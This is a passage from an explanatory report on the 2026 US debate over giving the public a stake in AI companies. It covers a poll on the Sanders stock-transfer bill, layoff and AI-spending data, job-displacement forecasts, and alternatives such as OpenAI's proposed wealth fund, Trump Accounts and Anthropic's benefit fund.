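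In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI regulation, 15% wanted the states to, and the rest were unsure. But Congress had moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor, including one that would require transparency and outside audits. That same week, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

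*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that had been made by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

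## Did layoffs and AI spending drive the support?

Fear of losing jobs to AI may have raised support for the stock transfer, but the Verasight survey can't show that it did. News coverage in July 2026 attributed the 69% support to technology companies cutting staff while spending more on AI. Some large companies were doing both, though the layoff figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Most respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, yet 63% said AI companies had made no difference to their own finances. Verasight has not published how support for the transfer varied with worry about jobs.

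### The explanation in the news

TNW argued most directly that layoffs and AI spending drove the support. It wrote that technology companies had made nearly a third of US layoffs between January and June 2026 while raising their capital spending (mostly on data centers and chips). It concluded that this contrast made people receptive to public ownership, an idea it called fringe "until the layoffs started." The headline of TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors* also described a surge in support as AI job losses mounted.

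Benjamin Leff, Verasight's chief executive, gave a related explanation. He said the public sees wealth funds as a way to return the AI industry's gains to society. But Verasight didn't ask respondents why they supported or opposed the transfer, so all of these explanations are guesses.

### Where "nearly a third of layoffs" comes from

The figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers announce. Its *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026) counted 443,604 cuts from January to June, of which 139,156 (31%) were in technology.

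TNW's figure is therefore correct as a share of announced cuts, but announced cuts are a small part of all job losses. US employers eliminate about 29 million jobs a year and create about 30 million, according to an economist quoted in Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*. At that rate, they would have eliminated about 14.5 million in six months, and Challenger's count would cover about 3% of them.

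Technology's share also grew partly because the government announced far fewer cuts. In the first half of 2025, when the Trump administration was shrinking the federal workforce, government accounted for 288,628 of the 744,308 announced cuts. A year later it accounted for 17,790. Technology's share still rose from 17% to 33% if government is left out of both years. But employers outside government and technology announced about a quarter fewer cuts than the year before, which doesn't fit TNW's description of a labor market absorbing one piece of bad news after another.

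Figures in Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) show that technology became less dominant in the second half of the year. The total for cuts that employers blamed on AI through November is from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same count.

| | January–June 2026 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 443,604 | 692,510 |
| Change from the same months of 2025 | −40% | −41% |
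| Technology | 139,156 (31%) | 178,450 (26%) |
| Blamed on AI | 101,743 (23%) | 142,393 (21%) |

From July to November, technology made up only about 16% of announced cuts. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts in November, the most of any industry and their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Total cuts that month were 71% higher than in October.

The official job figures for November were also poor. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that economists had expected a gain of 90,000. But unemployment had fallen from 4.4% in February to 4%, so there was still no sign of mass joblessness at the end of the year.

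### How employers blame AI for layoffs

Challenger records the reason an employer gives when it announces a cut. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that this is not an independent measure of what caused each cut. An employer that cites AI might mean that software now does the work, or that it wants to spend the salaries on AI instead. It might also be cutting costs and giving a reason that investors will like.

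Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, acknowledged the second possibility in commenting on April's figures. According to CME Group, he said the money for the jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. His account fits the July explanation fairly well, but it means the count combines workers whom AI replaced with workers whose pay went toward AI.

Investors sometimes reward companies for talking about AI. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* gives the extreme example of Allbirds, a sneaker maker whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a shift toward AI. A company in trouble could reasonably prefer announcing an AI strategy to admitting weak sales.

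The monthly numbers are also erratic. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, 14,029 in June and about 11,000 in July. The total for August to October was about 8,700, but November alone had 20,992, more than 16 times the October figure. AI's ability to do people's jobs can't have changed that much in a month. A few large announcements probably account for most of the swings.

Some of the announced cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Challenger's count doesn't separate near-term layoffs from later ones, according to a CME Group note on the data.

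The count could also be too low, because a company can replace departing workers with software, or stop hiring, without announcing anything. The Fortune article *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) described a survey of 750 chief financial officers at US companies. Their answers implied that AI would eliminate about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or 0.4% of the total. That is three and a half times the number of job cuts that employers had publicly blamed on AI by the end of November. But the figure was a forecast, and the same executives overestimated how much AI had raised productivity. Smaller companies in the survey also planned to hire more technical staff.

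### What the job data show

Economists who study employment records see a modest effect of AI on jobs so far. Elena Magrini of Lightcast, a labor market analytics firm, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers on a large scale. Joseph Briggs, head of the global economics team at Goldman Sachs Research, estimated in June that AI was reducing US job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 a month, mainly in fields such as technology, management consulting and graphic design.

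Young workers seem to be the main exception. In August, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement but said the AI employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%. This gap is roughly how far young people's employment has fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, and the payroll company ADP run a dashboard that tracks 4.6 million workers. It showed employment among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4% a year, according to *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

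Lichtenberg also reports that measures of "exposure" to AI disagree. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five of them. Some use records of what workers ask chatbots to do, while others rely on judgments of what AI could do in theory. They disagreed most about jobs that people commonly call high-risk, such as telemarketer, tax preparer and writer, so a finding about exposed workers depends partly on the choice of measure.

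### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

The evidence for the spending half of the explanation is stronger. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) lists their plans for 2026 as about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, or 80% more than in 2025. Some of this is for other projects, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI explains most of the increase.

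Few Americans would have noticed the benefits in the wider economy. Best Practice AI's *AI Productivity Paradox Persists, and CFOs Eye 0.5M Layoffs* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs finding that AI added nothing to US economic growth in 2025 despite the $410 billion.

The claim that "the same companies" were cutting jobs and spending more is true of some large ones. Oracle made significant cuts while racing to build data centers, and in March Meta was reportedly planning to cut 20% of its staff. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts* (2026) describes this pattern as industry-wide. But it also includes Block, a payments company that planned to cut more than 4,000 people, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Both spend far less than the four largest companies. Challenger's technology category covers all of them, so its total doesn't show how many cuts the big spenders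 made.

Layoffs could have paid for only a small part of the new spending. Even if each of the 139,156 technology jobs cut in the first half of 2026 had cost an employer $300,000 a year, a generous assumption, eliminating them all would save about $42 billion a year, roughly an eighth of the $330 billion increase at the four largest companies. People could still resent the contrast between layoffs and record spending.

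### Goldman Sachs and the 15 million workers

TNW's other main figure was Briggs' estimate that AI could displace more than 9% of the labor force, about 15 million workers, over a ten-year transition. These workers would have to leave their current positions and find new ones. Briggs said on Goldman's podcast that he "definitely" does not expect a future in which many people never find another job.

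The calculation starts with a forecast that AI will make US workers 15% more productive once companies have fully adopted it. It then uses history to estimate the resulting job losses. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*, each 1% rise in productivity from technology increases job destruction by 0.5% to 0.6% over the next two years. Multiplying by 15 gives 7.5% to 9%, close to the published figure.

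In January, Goldman's estimate was 6% to 7%, Fortune (2026) reported, and it assumed the same 15% gain in productivity. The estimate rose to over 9% because Goldman changed its method, not because AI had turned out to be more destructive than Goldman had thought. The old method was based on how many people were unemployed, while the new one includes everyone who has to leave a job. A person who loses a job on Friday and starts another on Monday would count under the new method but hardly at all under the old.

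If AI displaced 15 million workers evenly over ten years, 1.5 million would lose their jobs each year. That would add about 5% to the 29 million jobs that disappear in an ordinary year, and Briggs says creating new jobs 5% faster would be enough to absorb them. If most of the displaced workers found work within a year, AI would add less than one percentage point to the unemployment rate at its peak.

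The ten-year period is the most important assumption. If companies made the same change in three years, 5 million people a year would have to find new work, and many would compete for the same openings. Briggs' forecast also depends on AI creating jobs as earlier technologies did. He accepts that new jobs might not appear quickly enough to prevent some hardship.

### Altman and the economists who doubt a jobs crisis

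Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that an AI "jobs apocalypse" is unlikely. In May he told a conference that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had predicted, PYMNTS reported. Altman has an interest in calming the public about his product, but he was admitting that his own forecast was wrong, and the employment data support him so far.

Other AI executives were much gloomier. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, predicted that office jobs would crumble within 18 months, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected the number of entry-level office jobs to halve over a similar period, according to Angelo. News readers could have heard these predictions before the June survey.

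Neil Thompson, who studies technology and work at MIT, thinks forecasts like these confuse what AI can do with what companies will use it for. To automate a task, a company has to give the AI the right information, which may be private or scattered, and running the system has to cost less than paying a person. Most jobs also contain many tasks, and automating a few of them can raise or lower employment. Navigation software took over the hardest part of driving a taxi, so more people could do the job and pay fell. There were fewer proofreaders after spell-checkers took over the easiest part of their job, but their work was more skilled and better paid.

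Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects net job losses over the next five years but thinks they will be below 2% to 4%. He considers routine office work the most vulnerable, especially customer service and back-office jobs, which employ 8 to 9 million Americans. He rejects the idea that new jobs always replace old ones. Since 1980, he says, the economy has created fewer jobs for workers without a college degree than it did before. He expects larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers instead of helping them.

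A Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists found a similar division about a month before the July letter described below. Eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

TNW suggests that if Altman is right, the Sanders bill addresses the wrong problem. That would weaken the case for the bill but not eliminate it, because Sanders also makes two arguments that don't depend on mass unemployment. He says the public supplied the material that trained the models and should have a say in how the companies behave.

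### The letter of July 13

On July 13, the day after CNBC reported the poll, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a short statement called "We Must Act Now." Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

The statement says AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It lists risks, including "large-scale job displacement", and opportunities, such as major gains in living standards. It concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders should start studying the effects now and build institutions that steer AI toward helping people.

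The first two points use "may" and "could," and the statement gives no estimate of how many jobs AI will eliminate. It treats job losses and higher living standards as possible results of the same change. Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, compared the situation to driving in fog. (Lichtenberg credits that remark to Korinek.)

The statement also doesn't endorse any policy. It doesn't mention a wealth fund, a tax on AI companies or a transfer of stock, and Lichtenberg notes that it is neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions. UVA Darden (2026), the business school where Korinek teaches, calls it one contribution to an unsettled debate.

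It is hard to read the letter as support for Sanders, given who signed it. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that it had nearly 2,000 signatories within days, including Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right. They could agree that the economy might change enormously, but would presumably disagree about giving the government half of Nvidia. KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that some signatories were executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which would all owe the tax. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic.

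Schena discussed the letter together with the poll and the Sanders bill, but the letter can't have affected the poll because Verasight had finished its survey 24 days earlier. News of Goldman's higher estimate, on June 25, and Challenger's half-year totals, on July 1, also came too late. Respondents might have heard about Challenger's previous report, from early June, in which AI was the leading reason employers gave for cutting jobs. By then, technology made up 31% of the year's announced cuts.

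### What respondents said about jobs and money

Seventy-two percent of Verasight's respondents agreed that AI would lead to fewer job opportunities. Asked how concerned they were about AI leading to job loss, 47% said "very," 40% "somewhat" and 13% "not at all."

In the third question, respondents rated their anxiety about AI's implications in six areas of life. Nineteen percent felt a great deal of anxiety about employment and job security, the lowest share for any of the six, compared with about a third for privacy and for political decisions. Twenty-six percent felt no anxiety about employment. This is partly because retired people have less reason to worry about their own jobs, but many working people also seem to expect AI to affect other people's jobs more than theirs.

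Respondents then said whether various companies, politicians and institutions had made their own finances better or worse:

| | Better | Worse | No impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump's policies | 19% | 58% | 22% |
| Congressional Republicans | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| Congressional Democrats | 12% | 42% | 46% |
| The Federal Reserve | 10% | 36% | 53% |
| Big technology companies | 17% | 31% | 52% |
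| AI companies | 12% | 25% | 63% |
| Their own decisions | 46% | 22% | 32% |

Respondents chose "no impact" more often for AI companies than for anything else on the list. Thirty percent of respondents said they were worse off overall than a year earlier, but they were much more likely to blame politicians than AI.

Personal financial losses can't explain most of the support. In the poll, 69% backed the stock transfer, while 25% said AI companies had hurt their finances. Even if everyone in that 25% backed the transfer, the other 44 points, nearly two-thirds of the support, would have to come from people who reported no effect or a benefit.

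This doesn't rule out the July explanation. People can support a policy because they fear losing a job later or worry about their children or neighbors. Only 12% said AI companies had made them better off. People who read about record spending and trillion-dollar companies but have gained nothing from either might want a share even if they haven't lost anything.

The age breakdowns are the only published evidence on whether worry and support went together:

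| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect fewer job opportunities | 72% | 72% | 71% | 72% |
| Very concerned about job loss | 44% | 45% | 50% | 47% |
| Some or a great deal of anxiety about employment | 59% | 52% | 47% | 39% |
| AI companies made their finances worse | 30% | 28% | 24% | 20% |
| Support the stock transfer (unnamed version) | 81% | 69% | 66% | 62% |

General pessimism about jobs was almost the same at every age, so it can't explain why young adults were the most supportive. Reported financial harm and anxiety about employment both fell with age, as support did. This is mild evidence that personal exposure mattered more than a general expectation of fewer jobs.

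The age pattern is only mild evidence because other things also change with age. Seventy-two percent of people under 30 said Trump's policies had made them worse off, compared with 52% of those 65 and over, but that doesn't show that his policies created the demand for AI stock. Older people are also more likely to own shares that the transfer would make less valuable. A pattern across four age groups also doesn't show that the anxious people within each group were the ones who supported the transfer.

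### Why the survey can't show the cause

Verasight has not published support for the transfer among people who were very worried about job loss and among people who weren't. The totals alone fit almost any relationship between the two. In each of these invented cases, 47% of people are very concerned and 69% support the transfer:

| | Support among the very concerned | Support among everyone else |
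|---|---|---|
| Worry goes with support | 90% | 50% |
| No relationship | 69% | 69% |
| Worry goes with opposition | 55% | 81% |

The first case seems more plausible than the third, but nothing in the published results excludes either.

There was also no earlier survey to show whether support had risen, let alone whether layoffs had caused a rise. The bill was a day old and Verasight had never published this question before, so TNW had no earlier figure on which to base its statement that the public mood had shifted. If support depended on the total number of announced layoffs, it might even have fallen, since that total was 40% lower than in the first half of 2025.

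The claim that AI spending drove the support is even harder to test, because Verasight asked no questions about that spending. Its survey doesn't show whether respondents knew or cared that technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

Verasight could partly test the job-loss explanation with answers it already has, by publishing how support for the transfer varies with concern about job loss among people of the same age and party. If worried people were no more supportive than others, the explanation would be much weaker. Even if they were more supportive, that wouldn't prove the explanation, because a general dislike of AI companies could make people both worry about jobs and want to take half of the companies' stock.

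Verasight maintains a panel, so it could get better evidence by asking the original respondents again. It could then check whether those who had lost a job, or become more worried about losing one, had also become more supportive of the transfer. It could also compare states. Challenger counted 35,135 announced job cuts in Washington state in the first half of 2026, more than double the number a year earlier, while cuts in California fell. If layoffs drive support, it should have risen more in Washington than in California. But a national sample of 1,690 would include only about 40 people from Washington, so the comparison would need a much larger survey.

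An experiment would test this most directly. Verasight randomly varied the senator's name, and it could vary the context the same way. One group would read a sentence about technology layoffs before the stock-transfer question, another about AI spending, a third about both, and a fourth would read neither. Differences between the groups would show how much reading each fact changes people's answers, but not how much the real news had already changed them before June.

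With the June survey's design effect of 1.4, such an experiment would need about 1,900 respondents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Four groups would require around 7,600 people, more than four times the June sample.

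## What other plans would give the public a stake in AI companies?

The main alternative to the Sanders bill is a voluntary plan from OpenAI, in which AI companies would donate stock to a public fund. In July 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake in the company, worth about $43 billion. President Trump liked the idea of a public stake. By fall, his Treasury secretary was encouraging rich founders to donate to investment accounts for children. But by early December there was no sign that any leading AI developer had transferred stock to the government or a public wealth fund. The government does own stakes in other companies, after investing about $27 billion in industries such as chips, minerals and quantum computing.

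### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI proposed its "Public Wealth Fund" on April 6, about eight weeks before Sanders announced his plan. In the same policy paper, OpenAI also called for faster safety-net programs and quicker work on the electrical grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026).

OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every citizen a share of the growth that AI produces, including people who own no investments. In a passage in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI suggested that the fund could hold diversified long-term assets, including shares in both companies that develop AI and companies that use it. The fund could then pay citizens directly.

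In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI did not settle where the fund would get its first assets, but wrote that AI companies and policymakers should work this out together. It described all the ideas in the paper as "intentionally early and exploratory."

In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had made a more specific proposal, under which OpenAI would give the government a 5% stake through a public wealth fund and other American AI companies would give up similar stakes. The Next Web (TNW) noted in *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor the White House had confirmed the terms. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta were possible participants, but that none had indicated it would join.

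Altman had reportedly been pitching government ownership to officials since early 2025, more than a year before the 5% figure came out. When it did, OpenAI was waiting for the government's permission to release GPT-5.6 widely. The delay gave the company a good reason to seek favor in Washington, but it can't explain where the idea came from.

In *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, Nolan (2026) points out that a small donation before OpenAI sold shares to the public would cost the company relatively little and earn it a lot of political goodwill. OpenAI's existing owners would bear the cost. If the company created new shares equal to 5% of the new total, someone who owned 10% before would own 9.5% afterward. Under the Sanders bill, the same person would own 5%.

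A donation avoids the dispute over whether the government is seizing property, but it raises other legal questions. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that the administration would probably need Congress's permission to hold the stock. It might be able to use a government-affiliated body instead.

A nonprofit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business and legally controls it, so OpenAI and the government would also have to agree on whether the new shares carried votes and, if so, how those votes would fit with the foundation's control.

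There was no sign by early December that the two sides had reached an agreement. OpenAI has continued to pay for work on its policy ideas. In August, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced OpenAI grants to 14 independent projects. The grants support research and experiments but don't put any stock into a fund.

### How much is 5% worth?

The $42.6 billion figure comes from OpenAI's funding round in March, when investors valued the company at $852 billion:

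0.05 × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

Sanders claims his fund would be worth $7 trillion, about 164 times as much as OpenAI's transfer. The Next Web describes his transfer as worth ten times OpenAI's, which is right only for a single company. Sanders would take ten times as large a share, and the companies he would take it from are worth about 16 times as much as OpenAI in total.

The middle column of this table shows what would happen if every company Sanders wants to tax gave 5% instead. The payment figures are based on each fund paying out 5% of its value a year to 340 million people.

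| | 5% of OpenAI | 5% of all the companies | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the companies | $852 billion | $14 trillion | $14 trillion |
| Value of the fund | $42.6 billion | $700 billion | $7 trillion |
| Fund value per person | $125 | $2,059 | $20,588 |
| Yearly payment per person | $6 | $103 | $1,029 |

OpenAI's offer alone would therefore buy each American about one cup of coffee a year. Even the middle column depends on companies that have offered nothing. Norway's oil fund, by comparison, holds more than $390,000 for each Norwegian (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*).

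These values are also uncertain. They are based on what a few investors agreed to pay in a private funding round in March, and the stake could be worth much more or less by the time the public received it.

OpenAI's fund would be easier to diversify than Sanders's. Sanders would give up the control he wants if his fund sold its shares, but OpenAI's fund is mainly a way to distribute money, so it could sell the donated shares and buy a broad mix of investments. It would then depend much less on one company. But the public would have little or no say in how OpenAI behaved, and Sanders considers having that say more important than the checks.

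### What Trump and Vance have said

Trump raised the idea on June 5, when he told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public" and called this a partnership. Hours earlier, David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had attacked Sanders' plan as nationalization.

Trump and Sanders agreed that the public should own part of the AI industry, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, treats Trump's remarks as an endorsement of Sanders' reasoning. But the plan under discussion at the White House was voluntary, and industry sources told Nolan that the stakes might be between 1% and 5%. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, was much closer to Sanders because he wanted the government to force AI companies to hand over half their equity.

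Later in June, Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public" and promised that the public would become "very rich." Even if every company in the table gave 5% of its stock, that wouldn't make people very rich. The stock would be worth about $2,000 per person, and most people would presumably receive only a small part of that each year.

Vice President JD Vance said the president preferred equity to cash payouts, Tom's Hardware reported. Economists sometimes call this kind of approach "predistribution." The idea is to spread ownership of the assets that produce income, so that the government has less to redistribute later through taxes and benefits. Owners gain as a company grows and lose money if it fails, while a fixed payment stays the same unless politicians raise it.

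The distinction between equity and cash isn't clear-cut, because under both the Sanders bill and OpenAI's proposal, a fund would hold the stock and make payments to people. They couldn't sell their part of the fund or leave it to their children. A plan that put shares in people's own accounts would fit Vance's preference better.

Trump had also proposed a broader national wealth fund earlier. In 2025 he told the Treasury and Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department to draft a plan for it, and suggested the fund could buy TikTok. Schena, the Tufts professor who studies such funds, wrote in July 2026 that the administration had made little progress.

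Economists on the left and right objected that the United States has no surplus to invest. Norway saves money from oil, but the US government spends more than it collects, so it would have to borrow to buy stock. It would then lose money if the investments earned less than the interest on the debt. This is a good objection to a fund that buys shares, but it mostly doesn't apply to OpenAI's proposal or the Sanders bill, because both would give the government shares for free.

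### The $27 billion the government has already invested

While the national fund stalled, federal agencies were buying stakes in individual companies. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counted about $26.7 billion across 30 deals since Trump returned to office. The deals span several industries and don't form an AI fund. They include $400 million for MP Materials, which mines rare earths for magnets, and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that the government holds as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel.

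The government's largest stake is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025, the Commerce Department agreed to acquire 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion. By July 2026 this 9.9% stake was worth $42 billion, far more than the government had put into all 30 deals and almost exactly as much as OpenAI's reported offer.

The terms of the Intel deal give the government little control:

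- It has no seat on the board and no right to inside information.
- It has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.
- About a third of the shares are in escrow, which means that another party holds them until Intel meets certain goals under a Pentagon chip program.
- The government gave up its right to reclaim money, or share in profits, under an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

Sanders wants almost the opposite. His fund would vote its shares independently and put its own representatives on the board. Intel would probably owe his tax, because it sells chips for AI data centers. The Commerce Department's 9.9% stake would then shrink to about 5%, and the new fund would hold another 50%, giving the government roughly 55% of Intel's AI business.

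Four agencies hold the stakes. Roytburg lists 17 deals at Commerce, seven at Defense, six at the Development Finance Corporation and two at Energy. These add up to 32 rather than 30, perhaps because some deals involve two agencies. Estimates of the number of companies also vary. Lichtenberg reports that the Cato Institute estimated roughly 20 in early June.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which stakes to count. The Commerce Department announced nine quantum computing deals in a single week, and Roytburg describes them as closer to outlines than to signed agreements. Lichtenberg's examples from the Cato list include IBM, which develops AI models, but he lists it as a quantum computing company. The government did not acquire that stake as part of a plan to share AI profits.

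The legal basis for most of the holdings is weak. Only the Development Finance Corporation has clear authority from Congress to own stock, under a 2018 law meant for development projects abroad. A court could still decide that other laws give some of the other agencies enough authority. If OpenAI donated shares to the Commerce Department, the same problem would arise.

No agency keeps a complete list of the government's stakes in companies. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, keeps the fullest public record. Some of the companies are private and don't have to file reports with securities regulators, so outsiders can't easily check what the government owns.

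Federal budget rules also make the returns hard to follow. They count a stock purchase as spending, much like a grant, and provide little way to record a later gain. As a result, no budget document shows the $33 billion rise in the value of the Intel stake.

The government was more open about how it managed the stakes it took in banks and carmakers during the 2008 financial crisis. When Congress created the $700 billion rescue program that took those stakes, it also created a special inspector general's office, which reported on the program every quarter, and set up its own oversight panel. No comparable body oversees the government's current holdings.

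Trump's own finances make that gap more serious, because a president who owns shares in a company can profit personally from decisions about the government's stake in it. Accounts in his name began buying Intel stock in March 2026, months after the government's investment had pushed up the price. The White House says his children manage his assets through a trust, and nobody has accused him of insider trading.

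### Trump Accounts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has promoted Trump Accounts, which let Americans own stock directly. They are retirement accounts for children under 18 who have Social Security numbers, and a parent or guardian manages them. The government contributes $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 through 2028. *Bessent compares Trump Accounts to the GI Bill* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Treasury has automatically created accounts for more than 60 million children.

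The money normally goes into funds that track a broad index of American stocks, so it already buys a small stake in AI. Zuckerman notes that seven large technology companies with major AI investments make up about a third of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A child with $1,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 would have about $330 in those seven companies. Only part of that is a stake in AI, because some of the seven earn much of their money from phones, advertising or online shopping.

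On September 30, the Treasury began allowing people to donate individual stocks to the accounts, as long as the children keep them for at least five years. Donors can deduct the full market value and avoid tax on the gains. In *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?*, Brady (2026) explains that this is a much better deal for a founder than selling shares, paying the tax and donating the cash.

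Elon Musk responded in October by pledging to give every American child one share of SpaceX in 2027. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, so the gift would include a small stake in an AI developer. At $147.96 a share, the gift would be worth about $10.7 billion in total. Each child would get a little more than the $125 per person that OpenAI's 5% would provide.

Brady identifies several drawbacks. A single stock is riskier than an index fund, and the five-year rule would stop families from selling even if the company got into trouble. Parents can't refuse a particular stock, even if their jobs forbid them to own it. Donors can also favor places where they need political support. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said her own gift to more than 2 million children would put some extra emphasis on families near her home in central Texas, where the company has faced lawsuits and protests.

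The accounts also leave out adults, the people most likely to lose a job to AI in the next few years. Donors choose whether, when and how much to give, so the program gives the public no claim on a company whose owners would rather keep their shares.

Bessent said on November 20 that one of Anthropic's seven founders would make a large donation within weeks. EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026) reports that he didn't name the founder or give an amount, and that it was not clear whether the gift would be stock or cash. The donation would come from the founder's own wealth rather than from the company.

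### Anthropic's own fund

Anthropic was not discussing a government stake in June, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Financial Times. In October it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it would control itself. Under the plan in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic would commit 5% of its shares to the fund if its stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

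The 5% happens to match OpenAI's reported offer, but could be worth more than OpenAI's. If Anthropic goes public at the $2 trillion valuation Brady gives, 5% would be worth about $100 billion. But Anthropic would wholly own the fund, so moving shares into it would not give the public a stake.

Anthropic says this structure lets it switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Brady sees this flexibility as a weakness because the company's leaders could decide for themselves what counts as a public benefit. Anthropic has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations. When it announced the plan, it hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

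Musk, who runs a competing AI developer, urged Anthropic to give the shares to the public. The company did not say whether it would, as Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin (2026) reported in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*.

### Michael Bloomberg's objection

Michael Bloomberg, the media billionaire and former mayor of New York, opposes government ownership even if companies agree to it. In a July 20 column, he argued, as critics of the Sanders bill do, that the government can't regulate a company neutrally if it owns part of it. He expected officials and executives to trade favors in a "smoke-filled backroom." Roytburg (2026) describes the column in *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan*.

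This objection applies even to small stakes. A government with 5% of OpenAI and nothing in its competitors would have a reason to favor OpenAI, for example when deciding whose model to approve first. Equal stakes in every company would remove that reason, but the government would still be tempted to go easy on the whole industry.

Bloomberg thinks the public can share in AI's success without a fund. People already use AI for things like fraud detection and medical research, and economic growth should bring in more tax revenue. If AI companies contribute too little, he would change the tax code. He adds that people can buy shares once the companies go public.

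The public could buy shares in Anthropic on November 19. The company sold them at $83 in its initial public offering, but trading opened 34% higher, according to EconoTimes, so an ordinary investor who bought at the opening price would have paid about $111. Buying shares also requires spare money, which some of the people OpenAI's fund is meant to help don't have.

His tax proposal is stronger, because a tax could raise money without making the government an owner. But a tax on profits collects nothing from a company that loses money, even if its shares have made its founders billionaires. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Stock would give the public a claim on OpenAI's value now, before the company makes a profit, but the public would be left holding the shares if the company failed.

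### Schena's five questions

Schena's article connects the Verasight poll to the government's existing investments. He wrote it for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, and Fortune republished it on July 31. He begins with the finding that about seven in ten people supported the stock transfer, then asks whether a fund could protect workers from harm AI might cause.

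Schena says that owning even half of the AI industry would not ensure that the government helped a programmer who had lost a job. Income from its stakes in companies such as Intel goes back to the government with no specific purpose. If the government treated AI stock the same way, he knows of no rule or program that would direct the income to people AI had harmed.

He lists five questions that policymakers would have to answer before creating a fund. The Sanders bill answers most of them, while OpenAI's offer leaves several open:

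| Schena's question | Sanders bill | OpenAI's offer |
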